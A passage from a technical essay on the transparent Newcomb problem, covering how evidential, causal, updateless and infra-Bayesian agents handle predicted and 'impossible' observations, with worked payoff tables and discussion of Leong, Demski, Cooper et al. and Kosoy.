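where the sum runs over policies π. The agent considers one act at a time and uses its prior to estimate what it would do after other observations. In the calculations above, the prior included only 2/1 and 2/2, so the act in front of a full box determined the whole policy.

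When the prior includes more policies, the agent's expectations about its other acts can make it choose badly. Demski's list of variants includes a strict predictor, which fills B only if the agent would take one box whether B was full or empty. With a 1 per cent error rate, one-boxing in both cases is worth $990,000 and two-boxing in both is worth $11,000. One-boxing only when B is full is worth $10,990, and one-boxing only when B is empty is worth $10,010. If an agent sees B full and is certain that it would two-box if B were empty, it values one-boxing at $10,990 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it takes both boxes. If it sees B empty and is certain that it would two-box if B were full, it values one-boxing at $10,010 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it again takes both. Changing either act alone would lower its expected payoff, but changing both would raise it by $979,000.

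Only an agent that is almost certain of its other act has this problem. When B is full, the agent will take one box if it thinks that, given this act, there is at least about a 1 in 98,000 chance that it would also take one box when B is empty. When B is empty, the corresponding chance must be at least about 1 in 1,000. An evidential agent with a less extreme prior can therefore find the best policy here one act at a time, because each act is evidence about the other. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, and the agent's choice depends on its prior about itself. Dai found a similar gap in his original theory, which had assumed that choosing each output separately would produce the best overall strategy. He revised the theory so that the agent first chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up its act.

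## What should the agent believe after an observation its policy ruled out?

Suppose an agent is certain that the predictor follows the full-box rule and never errs. It commits to policy 2/1, then sees that box B is empty. Something must have gone wrong, but the agent's prior doesn't determine what. Updating by Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for the probability that the predictor made a mistake. This didn't matter when the agent compared whole policies, but now it has to decide whether to take the $1,000 in box A.

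### Leaving the decision to the policy

Perhaps the agent needs no new belief, because its policy already fixes what to do. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer who can perfectly predict an agent has a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay, so the agent's best policy is to refuse, because then he never releases it. If the agent finds that he has released it anyway, it still refuses, and it doesn't need to work out why he misjudged it.

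The policy is enough here because whether the agent ever faces the virus depends on how it would respond to it. Agents that would pay lose $100 million, while agents that would refuse lose nothing. The empty-box rule works the same way, so policy selection determines what to do with an empty box even though the agent expects never to see one.

Under the full-box rule, 1/1 and 2/1 tie, so their payoffs don't determine which one the agent should choose. An agent that breaks ties by taking the first policy on its list might choose 1/1. If it then saw an empty box, it would leave the $1,000 behind for no reason.

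The agent could instead leave the tie open and decide only if it ever sees B empty. That does no harm under this rule, but the agent would then face the original question again. Dominance favours taking both boxes. An evidentialist, however, must first determine whether the act is evidence about the contents, and that again requires probabilities conditional on an event with probability zero.

### Starting from conditional probability

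Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti proposed in the 1930s that conditional probability should be the basic notion, not something to calculate from unconditional probabilities. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives three conditions that such a function μ must meet:

- μ(U | U) = 1.
- μ(V<sub>1</sub> or V<sub>2</sub> | U) = μ(V<sub>1</sub> | U) + μ(V<sub>2</sub> | U), if V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> cannot both happen.
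- μ(V | U) = μ(V | X) × μ(X | U), if V can happen only when X does, and X only when U does.

A Popper function meets these conditions and a few others about which events can be conditioned on. An event can qualify even if its probability is zero, so "given that I see B empty" makes sense for a 2/1 agent.

The third condition is the usual ratio rule without the division. Let U be everything the agent considers possible given its policy, X the event that it sees B empty, and V the event that it sees B empty because the predictor erred. Then μ(V | U) and μ(X | U) are both zero, so the condition becomes 0 = μ(V | X) × 0. Any value of μ(V | X) satisfies this, so the agent may be certain that the predictor erred, certain that it misperceived B, or anything in between.

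Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, makes the point more generally. Given two Popper functions defined on the same events, one can replace the first function's probabilities given conditions of probability zero with the second's and still have a Popper function. Pruss concludes that these probabilities have no logical connection to the rest of the function. Two agents could therefore agree about everything before looking, draw opposite conclusions from the empty box, and both be coherent.

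The conditions restrict how an agent's beliefs after different null events can relate to each other. Suppose the agent learns that the predictor, its own eyes or the whole set-up has failed, and thinks the predictor is 100 times as likely to be at fault as its eyes. If it then learns that the set-up is genuine, it must keep those odds of 100 to 1. But the conditions don't specify where the odds should come from.

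### Ranking the possible failures

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, represent an agent's beliefs as a list of probability distributions, p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on. The agent compares two options by their expected utility under p<sub>1</sub>, and uses each later distribution only if the options tie under all the earlier ones. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

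In their example, someone bets on a die that will almost certainly land on a face but could conceivably come to rest on an edge. The distribution p<sub>1</sub> gives each face a probability of 1/6, and p<sub>2</sub> gives each of the 12 edges a probability of 1/12. One bet pays $1 if the die shows a two or lands on any edge. Another pays only if it shows a one. The second bet is better if it pays even slightly more than $1. If it pays exactly $1, the bets are equally good under p<sub>1</sub>, and the first is better because it also pays on edges. The agent therefore treats edges as infinitely less likely than faces but still takes them into account.

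When the agent observes something, it discards every distribution that gave the observation probability zero and updates the others as usual. Halpern interprets the list of distributions as a series of hypotheses about how the world works, where the agent moves to the next one when an observation refutes the current one.

One possible ordering for the transparent problem has the predictor and the agent's eyes both working under p<sub>1</sub>, the predictor erring under p<sub>2</sub>, and the eyes erring under p<sub>3</sub>. With this ordering, a 2/1 agent that sees B empty discards p<sub>1</sub> and concludes that B is empty. Swapping p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> would make it conclude that B is full and only looks empty. The agent has to choose the order before it looks, and the problem statement doesn't specify one.

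Either order still breaks the tie between 1/1 and 2/1. Both policies pay $1,000,000 under p<sub>1</sub>. If the predictor errs, 2/1 pays $1,000 and 1/1 pays nothing. If the eyes err, 2/1 pays $1,001,000 and 1/1 pays $1,000,000. The agent therefore prefers 2/1 even before it looks, without giving either failure a positive probability in the ordinary sense. An agent whose list gives every possibility a positive probability somewhere never chooses an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Blume and colleagues call this property admissibility. They point out that a related system by Roger Myerson, which has a separate preference for each event the agent might learn, does not guarantee it. Popper functions don't guarantee it either. They can supply a belief once the agent sees that B is empty, but an agent that compares policies beforehand by ordinary expected utility still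 finds a tie.

One can also combine the list into a single distribution by using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If the predictor errs with infinitesimal probability ε and the agent's eyes err with probability ε², the agent can use Bayes' rule again because it never divides by zero. It then assigns a probability infinitesimally close to 1 to the predictor having erred. If ε and ε² are swapped, it assigns that probability to its eyes having erred instead.

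### Trembling hands

Game theorists met this problem when they asked what players should do after a move that nobody was supposed to make. Suppose a shop earns 10 if no rival opens nearby, 4 if a rival opens and they share the market, and 0 if a rival opens and the shop starts a price war. The rival profits only if they share. If the shop plans a price war, the rival does best to stay away, and the shop then loses nothing by having the plan. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if a rival did open, the shop would earn more by sharing the market than by fighting.

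Reinhard Selten's remedy, in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975), was to suppose that players' hands tremble, so any move might occur by mistake. Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, quotes Selten's idea of rationality as the limit of bounded rationality as the bounds gradually disappear. If the rival opens by mistake with probability ε, a plan to fight earns the shop 10 × (1 − ε), and a plan to share earns 4ε more. Sharing is better however small ε is, so allowing for mistakes rules out the threat to fight.

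*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) also specifies what players believe at every point in the game, including points they do not expect to reach. Given these beliefs, every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) explains that players derive their beliefs from Bayes' rule along the expected path. Elsewhere, their beliefs are limits of the beliefs they would have if every move had some chance of occurring.

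The same method works for a 2/1 agent that sees B empty. Let the predictor err with probability *a*ε and the eyes with probability *b*ε, and let ε shrink towards zero. The probability that the predictor is to blame approaches

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

The limit exists, but it can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on the choice of *a* and *b*. Game theorists have the same freedom in choosing beliefs. According to the economist Milchtaich, the standard solution is to state the beliefs as part of the equilibrium, alongside the strategies, because Bayes' rule does not determine them.

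An unexpected move may also have a cause other than a slip. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé 2025) uses slightly different payoffs and rare "behavioral types". A player who sees an unexpected move may then suspect that the opponent was never playing the supposed strategy. In the transparent problem, the corresponding suspicion is that nobody predicted anything.

The comparison with game theory works well for the tie under the full-box rule. What the agent would do with an empty box doesn't affect how often it sees one, so a small chance of error favours the act that pays more there. The comparison fails under the empty-box rule, because the shop takes the rival's strategy and the chance of a mistake as given when it considers changing its plan, while the predictor responds to the agent's plan. If the rival could read the shop's plan in the same way, it would open whenever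 the shop planned to share, and for small ε the shop would do better to keep its threat. Likewise, trembles do not remove the reason for leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box, because an agent that planned to take it would see an empty box nearly every time.

Blume and colleagues prove that the best overall plan is also best given each thing the agent might learn, a result close to backward induction. But in their framework the agent learns which of several states has occurred, and the probabilities of these states do not depend on its plan. Under the empty-box rule, "B looks empty" isn't such a state, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

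### How the admitted errors determine the belief

In practice, no agent should be completely certain that its own eyesight is perfect, that the predictor is perfect and that the whole story is true. Once it assigns each failure some probability, Bayes' rule gives an answer that depends on those probabilities. In an invented example, the predictor errs once in 10,000 games, the agent misreads the box once in a million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that no real predictor exists, in which case the box is empty half the time.

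| Explanation for seeing B empty | Calculation | Prior probability | Probability after seeing B empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real predictor, and B is empty | 0.001 × 0.5 | 0.0005 | 83.2% |
| The predictor erred | 0.999 × 0.0001 | 0.0000999 | 16.6% |
| The agent misread a full box | 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.2% |

An agent that considered only an error by the predictor or by its own eyes would be 99 per cent sure that the predictor had erred. Adding the possibility that the predictor is a sham reduces this to about 17 per cent, even though the agent was 99.9 per cent confident beforehand that the predictor was real. This is because a sham predictor leaves the box empty in half of all games, whereas a real one leaves it empty for a 2/1 agent in only one game in 10,000.

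The better the predictor is supposed to be, the more an apparent failure suggests that the agent has been misinformed about it. If the predictor erred only once in a million games, the probability that there was no predictor would rise to 99.6 per cent. An agent will respond to an "impossible" observation by doubting the story, unless it is certain the story is true, in which case it has no ordinary posterior.

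The calculation also assumes that the agent is right about itself, and Arbital's indignant players may be wrong about themselves. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would actually take both boxes if B were full. The probability that B is empty because the predictor correctly foresaw this is then about 62 per cent, and the probability that there is no predictor falls to about 31 per cent.

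### From belief to act

Under the full-box rule, none of this changes what the agent should do with an empty box. The same three failures can put a 1/2 agent in front of an apparently empty box under the empty-box rule, but there the right act depends on which failure it is. The next table compares the two acts for an agent that updates on seeing B empty and then, as EDT requires, conditions on each act. It assumes the agent is certain that, if B were full, it would take one box under the full-box rule and both under the empty-box rule.

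| Failures the agent admits | Full-box rule: one box | Both boxes | Empty-box rule: one box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the predictor may err | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Only the eyes may err | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| There may be no predictor | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| All three, with the figures above | $1,663 | $2,663 | $1,663 | $1,000 |

Under the full-box rule, the prior policy is to take both boxes when B looks empty, and the updated agent does the same in every row. Under the empty-box rule, the prior policy is to take one box, but the updated agent does so in only two rows. If misperception is the only possible error, an agent that takes one box under this rule must have misread a full box, because the predictor would have filled B. If the agent takes both, the predictor would have foreseen that and left B empty. The agent's choice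 is therefore evidence about whether a box that looks empty contains a million dollars.

This also explains the last row. If the agent takes one box, the chance that it misread the box is about 0.17 per cent, but that chance of getting $1,000,000 is worth $1,663, more than the $1,000 it gives up. The agreement with the prior policy is sensitive to the chance that there is no predictor. If that chance were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, taking one box would be worth about $907, and the updated agent would take both. A causal agent that updated would take both either way.

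This change barely affects the prior policy. With the original figures, 1/2 is worth about $1,000,400 under the empty-box rule and 2/2 about $1,600. Doubling the chance that there is no predictor changes each by about $500. The post *Counterfactual Strategies* describes the commitment to take a visibly empty box as "sacrifice yourself for yourself". The agent in front of the empty box almost certainly gets nothing in return, but the predictor nearly always fills the box because the agent is willing to take it empty.

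A formula shows when such conflicts can arise. Let *o* be the unexpected observation, and compare two policies that differ only in whether they prescribe *a* or *b* after it. Write P<sub>a</sub> and P<sub>b</sub> for the probabilities of observing *o* under each policy, and U<sub>a</sub> and U<sub>b</sub> for the expected payoffs after it. If the agent expects the same payoff W under either policy when it observes something else, the difference in value is

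V<sub>a</sub> − V<sub>b</sub> = P<sub>a</sub>U<sub>a</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>U<sub>b</sub> + (P<sub>b</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)W.

When P<sub>a</sub> and P<sub>b</sub> are equal and positive, the last term disappears and the better policy is the one with the higher payoff after *o*, so choosing a policy in advance and choosing after updating give the same result. When both are zero, the policies tie, and the agent can use its revised belief to choose between them without contradicting its plan. The two methods can conflict only when P<sub>a</sub> and P<sub>b</sub> differ. Under the empty-box rule they differ by almost 1, and W is about $1,001,000, so the last term outweighs anything the agent could gain from an empty box.

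Policies 1/1 and 2/1 tie under the full-box rule, so even a tiny difference can decide which is better. With the three failures above, 2/1 is worth about 60 cents more, because its followers take the $1,000 in the roughly 6 games in 10,000 where B looks empty. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is using the empty-box rule, under which a 1/1 agent gets $1,000,000 and a 2/1 agent gets $1,000. That chance costs 2/1 about $1 on average, which makes 1/1 better by about 40 cents.

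Suppose a 1/1 agent then sees B empty. It would get about $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and an agent that updated on seeing B empty would take them. The 1/1 agent's policy was to leave the money in case the predictor was using the empty-box rule. But a predictor using that rule would almost certainly have filled B for this agent, so the chance that the predictor was using it is now only about 1 in 6 million.

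## Could the agent be inside the prediction?

An agent that sees something its policy ruled out can suspect that the predictor made a mistake, that it misperceived the boxes, or that the game was described to it incorrectly. It can also suspect that it is part of the prediction. Under the full-box rule, the predictor might make its forecast by running a copy of the agent and showing the copy a full box. If the agent is a two-boxer, the copy sees a full box and takes both boxes, though it never collects any money.

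### Impossible situations and the inputs that represent them

It is not obvious what a perfect predictor's prediction is about. Chris Leong discusses this in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who predicts perfectly never gives a lift to an agent that never pays, so supposing that such an agent is in the city contradicts the problem statement. From that contradiction, one could prove both that the agent would pay and that it wouldn't, as with the logical impossibilities in FDT.

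Adding a little noise would remove the contradiction here too. But Leong doesn't want to replace the perfect driver with one who makes rare mistakes, because an agent may reasonably act differently depending on whether the predictor can err.

Leong solves this by asking how the agent responds to an input that represents the situation. An agent that pays can observe that it is in the city. We give its observations, including the problem statement, to the decision algorithm of an agent that never pays. The algorithm returns an answer even though a perfect driver would never let that agent make those observations. In the transparent problem, we take what a 2/1 agent sees, a full box B, and give it as input to a 2/2 agent. The 2/2 agent's answer is "take both", so the predictor leaves B empty.

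The input has to be specific. If a full box could come with either a red or a green light, an agent might respond differently to each, and we would have to specify which light the predictor's rule uses. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory already works very similarly, since Dai's algorithm S returns an output for every input X.

This makes the prediction well defined, but it doesn't give an evidential agent a value for taking both boxes. If only the real agent sees anything, the event "B is full and the agent takes both" still has probability zero.

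### Deliberating as if one had forgotten the full box

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Leong considers an agent that sees the million and knows the predictor is perfect. This agent can infer that it will take only box B. Since only one act fits what the agent knows, Leong thinks it is trivial to ask what the agent should do. To get a real choice, we have to deliberate as if we had forgotten some of this knowledge.

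Leong erases both the agent's decision and the fact that B is full. This leaves two consistent possibilities: the agent sees B full and takes one box, or it sees B empty and takes both. Leong also considers how the agent fares at the end whatever it sees, not only when it sees the million. One-boxing then brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

How much to erase depends on the problem. Leong adds a second stage in which one-boxers choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that forgets everything about how it decides can't work out what one-boxing is worth, because it doesn't know what it would choose next. Leong therefore evaluates policies that cover all three choices. The best policy takes both boxes and then the $10 million, for $10,001,000 in total. The best one-boxing policy yields $1,002,000. Erasure then gives the same result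 as choosing a policy with the prior.

A commenter on the post denied that a choice is trivial whenever the agent can infer what it will do. In the commenter's example, a predictor cooks dinner for a guest and serves only dishes it predicts the guest will eat. A guest who dislikes pudding should be disposed to refuse it, because then the predictor never serves it. Yet any guest who finds pudding on the table can infer that they will eat it. The commenter also thought that "forgetting" had too many free parameters to simplify the problem much. Leong had no general criterion for what to erase, but replied that the possibilities left after erasure are at least consistent.

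Leong later thought "erasure" was a misleading name for what happens in the transparent problem, because we only need to weaken "the agent sees a full box" to "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor is simulating the agent seeing one", not forget the full box. Leong thinks this assumption is natural to relax because of social convention, not mathematics.

One commenter thought the problem needed no repair and wrote a small Haskell program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. In such a program, the predictor can call the agent's function with the input "full" and fill the box only if the function returns "one". The program then calls the function again with the real contents. If the agent always takes both boxes, the first call returns "both", so the box stays empty. The second call also returns "both", and the agent gets $1,000.

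Leong answered that a valid proof can start from a false premise, so the commenter also had to justify the program as a model of the problem. The usual wording is that you see a full box, not that you or a simulation of you sees one. Leong accepted the second reading but wanted an argument for it, and the commenter agreed that they had no real dispute. Leong seems right about the wording. When the program runs with a two-boxer, a full box appears only as an input to a function, so the program never produces the situation in the usual wording.

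### The calculation with a perfect simulation

Suppose the predictor runs one exact simulation of the agent, shows it a full box B, and fills the real box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent takes both boxes whenever it sees B empty, and it cares only about how much money the real agent gets.

| Act on seeing B full | Simulated agent sees | Real agent sees | Real agent gets | Chance that an agent seeing B full is simulated |
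|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | B full | B full | $1,000,000 | 1/2 |
| Both boxes | B full | B empty | $1,000 | 1 |

An agent that sees B full doesn't know whether it is real or simulated. If it takes one box, both instances do, and the real agent gets $1,000,000. If it takes both, it must be the simulation, and the real agent gets $1,000. Conditioning on two-boxing is now defined, because an instance of the agent can see a full box and take both. So ordinary EDT, applied to a single act after updating, recommends taking one box. Its values match those of policies 2/1 and 2/2 with a perfect predictor.

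These values don't depend on how likely the agent thought it was to be simulated, as long as it didn't rule this out. The agent also doesn't need Garrabrant's step of conditioning every instance at once, because its own act is already perfect evidence of what the other instance does.

The same reasoning works under the empty-box rule, where the simulated agent sees an empty box. An agent that sees B full knows that it is real and takes both boxes. If it sees B empty and takes one box, it must be simulated, and the real agent will find B full and get $1,001,000. If it takes both, the real agent gets $1,000. EDT therefore recommends policy 1/2, as policy selection does. With a perfect simulation, an agent that follows this policy leaves $1,000 beside an empty box only in the simulation, so it loses no real money by doing so.

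Some null events remain. Under the full-box rule, neither instance of a 2/1 agent ever sees B empty, so the simulation doesn't determine what this agent should believe if it finds an empty box. An agent that is already certain it will take one box still can't condition on taking both.

### What the argument requires

The agent must be unable to tell whether it is simulated. If it could tell, it could take one box in the simulation and both in reality, leaving with $1,001,000 and making the prediction false. Treutlein (2017) notes in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that a simulation would fail in its purpose if its subject knew it was simulated. He concludes that uncertainty about being simulated makes a decision theory's reasoning "more updateless", because the agent no longer knows its position in the problem.

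But Leong argues that an accurate simulation only has to make the same decisions as the agent, so the predictor could model just the parts of the mind that deal with decision problems. If such a model has no experiences, an agent that is sure it has experiences could rule out being the model. Another participant in the discussion thought there was no sharp boundary between an agent and a simulation of it, since someone could replace a brain's neurons with artificial parts one by one.

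The agent must also care about the real agent's money. Suppose instead that each instance wants to spend the money in the boxes it sees, and that the simulated agent can spend simulated dollars. Whichever instance is choosing then gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, so EDT recommends both. If simulated dollars are worthless and each instance wants real money only for itself, EDT still recommends one box. An agent that one-boxes has an even chance of being the instance that gets $1,000,000, whereas an agent that two-boxes in front of a full box is certainly simulated and gets nothing. A causal agent with the same aim would take both, because its choice can only bring it money if it is real, and in that case taking both brings $1,000 more.

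Finally, this argument requires the predictor to simulate the agent. Leong objects that the predictor might work out the agent's choice by high-level reasoning, without running anything like the agent. Suppose a predictor uses statistics about similar people and is right 99 per cent of the time. It simulates no one, so an agent that sees a full box knows that it is real, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Yet policy 2/1 is still worth $990,010 and policy 2/2 only $11,000. If the statistics were perfect, EDT would again be unable to assign a value to taking both boxes after seeing a full one.

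A small doubt about the predictor's method can change EDT's recommendation. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in 1 game in 100,000 and uses statistics in the rest, with the same error rate. In 100,000 games, a two-boxer would see about 1,000 real full boxes and one simulated one. An agent that sees B full and takes both therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being simulated, in which case the real agent can expect only $11,000. This reduces the value of taking both by about $990, almost all of the $1,000 gained from box A. If simulations are slightly more common, EDT recommends taking only box B.

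In practice, an evidential agent could often reach the updateless recommendation while still updating. But under this argument, its choice depends on how the predictor works, not only on how accurate the predictor is. An agent that uses its prior to choose a policy needs to know only the accuracy.

### A box that appears to be full

Demski has proposed a version of the problem that doesn't describe how the predictor works. He is concerned with whether an agent's beliefs match what happens in the problem. If the predictor imagines an agent that is certain B is full when B is empty, that agent has a false belief through no fault of its own. In Demski's version, the imagined agent knows only that B looks full, and its probability that B is full must be accurate. The predictor may imagine only agents that know they might be imaginary.

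If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes never actually faces a full box. If such an agent seems to see one and considers taking both boxes, it should conclude that it exists only in the prediction and that the real agent will get $1,000. An agent that would take one box can expect the real agent to get $1,000,000.

As in the earlier case of the agent with unreliable eyesight, two-boxing is evidence that the million isn't there. But here the agent's eyes work properly, and the appearance of a full box comes from the predictor's question. In Demski's version, the predictor also can't ask how the agent would respond if the agent were certain that B was full, although an agent's algorithm might return an answer to that input too.

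### How a causal agent can reach the same policy

A causal agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to be simulated. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with the original problem, where box B is opaque. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing, so CDT recommends one box. In the transparent problem under the full-box rule, the advantage is $499,000, because the real agent can take the $1,000 if it finds B empty.

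The agent's beliefs about which instance it is, called self-locating beliefs, are harder to settle when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a fair coin, simulates the agent if the coin lands tails, and fills the opaque box at random if it lands heads. There is therefore one instance of the agent after heads and two after tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, with Beauty waking once after heads or twice after tails and having no memory of the other waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being simulated. "Thirders" give each expected instance equal weight, which raises the probability of tails to 2/3 and the chance of being simulated to 1/3.

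With $1,000 in box A, CDT recommends taking only box B on either view, but the methods' recommendations can differ when A holds more. The table gives the highest amount in A at which each method recommends taking only B, when B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing.

| Method | Highest amount in box A |
|---|---|
| Policy selection with the prior | $500,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $500,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $333,333 |
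| EDT with thirding | $666,667 |
| EDT with halfing | $500,000 |

A thirder who uses CDT acts as the best advance policy prescribes, and so does a halfer who uses EDT. A thirder who uses EDT counts the simulation twice, first by giving tails extra weight because it produces two instances, and then by treating each act as evidence about what both instances do. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists double-counting among the known objections to such combinations, along with the agent's accepting bets at different times that together guarantee a loss.

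Cooper and colleagues ask whether self-locating beliefs can always reconcile CDT with the best advance policy. They measure a policy's advance value by conditioning on it, as the evidential form of policy selection does. An earlier theorem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein covers problems where everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. It shows that in these problems, if the agent is a thirder, the best advance policy is ratifiable for CDT, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate.

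Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors and other agents that depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If small changes in the probabilities with which the agent chooses each act produce proportionately small changes in the predictor's behaviour, the dependence is differentiable, and suitable self-locating beliefs make the best advance policy ratifiable. One method represents the dependence as a set of simulations. Another, Generalised Generalised Thirding, needs no simulations. It has the agent give more weight to being a part of its environment the more strongly that part responds to small changes in the agent's policy.

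The second method can cover a predictor that uses genes or statistics. The paper suggests that an agent might identify with anything certain to act as it does, even a prediction in someone's mind. This makes the beliefs harder to interpret, since a table of statistics can't see a full box or be unsure where it is. The paper also allows an agent to assign some probability to being a twin whose shoes are visibly a different colour from its own. Such probabilities work as weights for making decisions, but they no longer look like beliefs about where the agent is.

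### Limits of the result

A ratifiable policy need not be the best one. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who makes her decision twice with no memory of the first time. Dorothea models each of Theodora's decisions as the result of three simulations of Dorothea, with Theodora following the majority five times in six. Three policies are ratifiable for Dorothea: never cooperating (with an advance value of about 2.08), cooperating with probability about 0.36 (about 1.68), and cooperating with probability about 0.88 (about 2.19). The third is the best possible policy and the second is the worst.

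The transparent problem has two possible observations. An appendix to the paper extends the results to problems like this by considering one observation at a time. With Demski's strict predictor, which requires one-boxing after both observations, this can leave an agent stuck at policy 2/2, because changing only one of its two acts gains nothing. Policy 2/2 is therefore ratifiable, even though 1/1 would bring $1,000,000.

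The results also require the dependence to be at least continuous. A predictor that fills B only for agents certain to take one box breaks this condition, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking both makes it leave B empty. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem without continuity, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best advance policy ratifiable. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, recognizes that its act affects what that copy does, and gives no probability to being in a situation that its policy rules out.

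Their other assumption is that the agent and everything that depends on it randomize independently once their policies are fixed. A perfect predictor might violate this too. If the agent decides by tossing a coin, an independent simulation would match its choice only half the time, so the predictor would also have to foresee how the real coin lands.

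## Can an agent learn what to do after observations that never occur?

The agents discussed so far already know which rule the predictor follows. An agent that didn't know could play the transparent problem many times and adjust its policy based on the results. But suppose the predictor is perfect and uses the full-box rule, and the agent's current policy is to take both boxes if B is full. The agent then never sees B full, so it never finds out what it would get by taking only B in that case.

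Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, thinks Newcomb-like problems matter because they show where standard accounts of agency give silly answers. She considers CDT and EDT too simple to be good targets, since both assume that the agent already knows how the world works. She would rather test reinforcement learning, the standard theory of agents that use rewards to learn how to act in different situations. According to Kosoy, a standard reinforcement learner finds the best policy if it plays the original Newcomb problem repeatedly, but not in every Newcomb-like game. For example, in the transparent problem with a noisy predictor, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whenever the learner finds B full, so it learns to take both, and after that it rarely finds B full.

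### Planning for the worst case

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) proposed a different kind of learner. An ordinary Bayesian learner needs at least one hypothesis that describes its environment completely, which it can't have if the environment contains a predictor that models the learner in detail. LessWrong's topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* presents infra-Bayesianism as a solution to this problem that builds on earlier work on imprecise probability.

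An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe only part of the environment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an agent watching a sequence of bits. The agent might suppose that every even-numbered bit is zero and have no opinion about the others. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that make the even-numbered bits zero. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst, and picks the policy with the best worst case. If it has several hypotheses, it gives each one a weight and judges each policy by the weighted average of its worst cases.

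In this scheme, the agent is uncertain about the predictor. A hypothesis in reinforcement learning specifies what the agent will observe after each act, so "the predictor knows what I will do" doesn't have the right form. Kosoy's hypothesis instead leaves open which policy the predictor expects. The agent then needs some reason to disregard the possibilities in which the predictor is wrong.

Her original device was an imaginary state of infinite reward, which the agent enters if it ever does something the predictor didn't foresee. This is consistent with everything the agent observes, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case also never counts on reaching the state, since infinite reward is never the worst case. In the original problem, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and infinite reward otherwise, so its worst case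 is $1,000,000. A two-boxer's worst case is $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

### Removing probability instead of adding reward

Diffractor and Kosoy now call the notation of their introduction obsolete and recommend a sequence by Brittany Gelb, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Its fifth part, from December 2025, works through several Newcomb-like problems without the infinite reward. Instead, it removes the probability of any course of events in which the agent contradicts the prediction. The remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is the probability of a contradiction.

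The agent now minimizes expected loss, where a loss of zero is the best possible outcome. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts as a perfect result, much as it did with infinite reward.

In Gelb's coin-toss problem, which resembles Barnett's, part but not all of the probability can disappear. A perfect predictor asks for $100 after heads, and after tails it gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. The loss is how far the agent falls short of $10,000. If the predictor foresaw payment, an agent that pays loses $10,100 after heads and nothing after tails, an average of $5,050. If the predictor expected a refusal, paying after heads is a contradiction, so only tails counts, and the average is half of $10,000, or $5,000. The worst case is $5,050 for an agent that pays and $10,000 for one that refuses, because the predictor may have foreseen the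 refusal. The agent therefore pays, as policy selection with the prior recommends.

An infra-Bayesian agent can update on the toss and still stick to this plan. Kosoy explained on AXRP that updating each distribution in the set separately would discard what the agent stood to gain or lose in the other branch. Her update therefore also keeps the prior probability of the branch the agent is in and the utility the agent expected from the branches that did not occur.

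Chris Leong objected that the infinite reward contributes nothing, since the modeller assigns it to the cases the agent ought to ignore and could simply cross those cases out instead. Leong thought the method only returned what its designers had put in, and cited its failure in the transparent problem as evidence.

Kosoy replied that the newer version needs no imaginary state and that Leong had missed the more central point, which was about learning. Diffractor had also argued in 2021 that the imaginary state isn't arbitrary. Suppose an agent starts with a description of the whole world, including its own policy, and asks what would happen if it followed a particular policy. If it updates on that policy in the natural way for a worst-case planner, the probability of every other policy becomes guaranteed utility, and the imaginary state appears automatically. Even so, Leong seems right that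 someone has to write the link between prediction and policy into the hypothesis, and the infra-Bayesian claim has to be that an agent could learn such a hypothesis from experience.

### Four possible predictions and four policies

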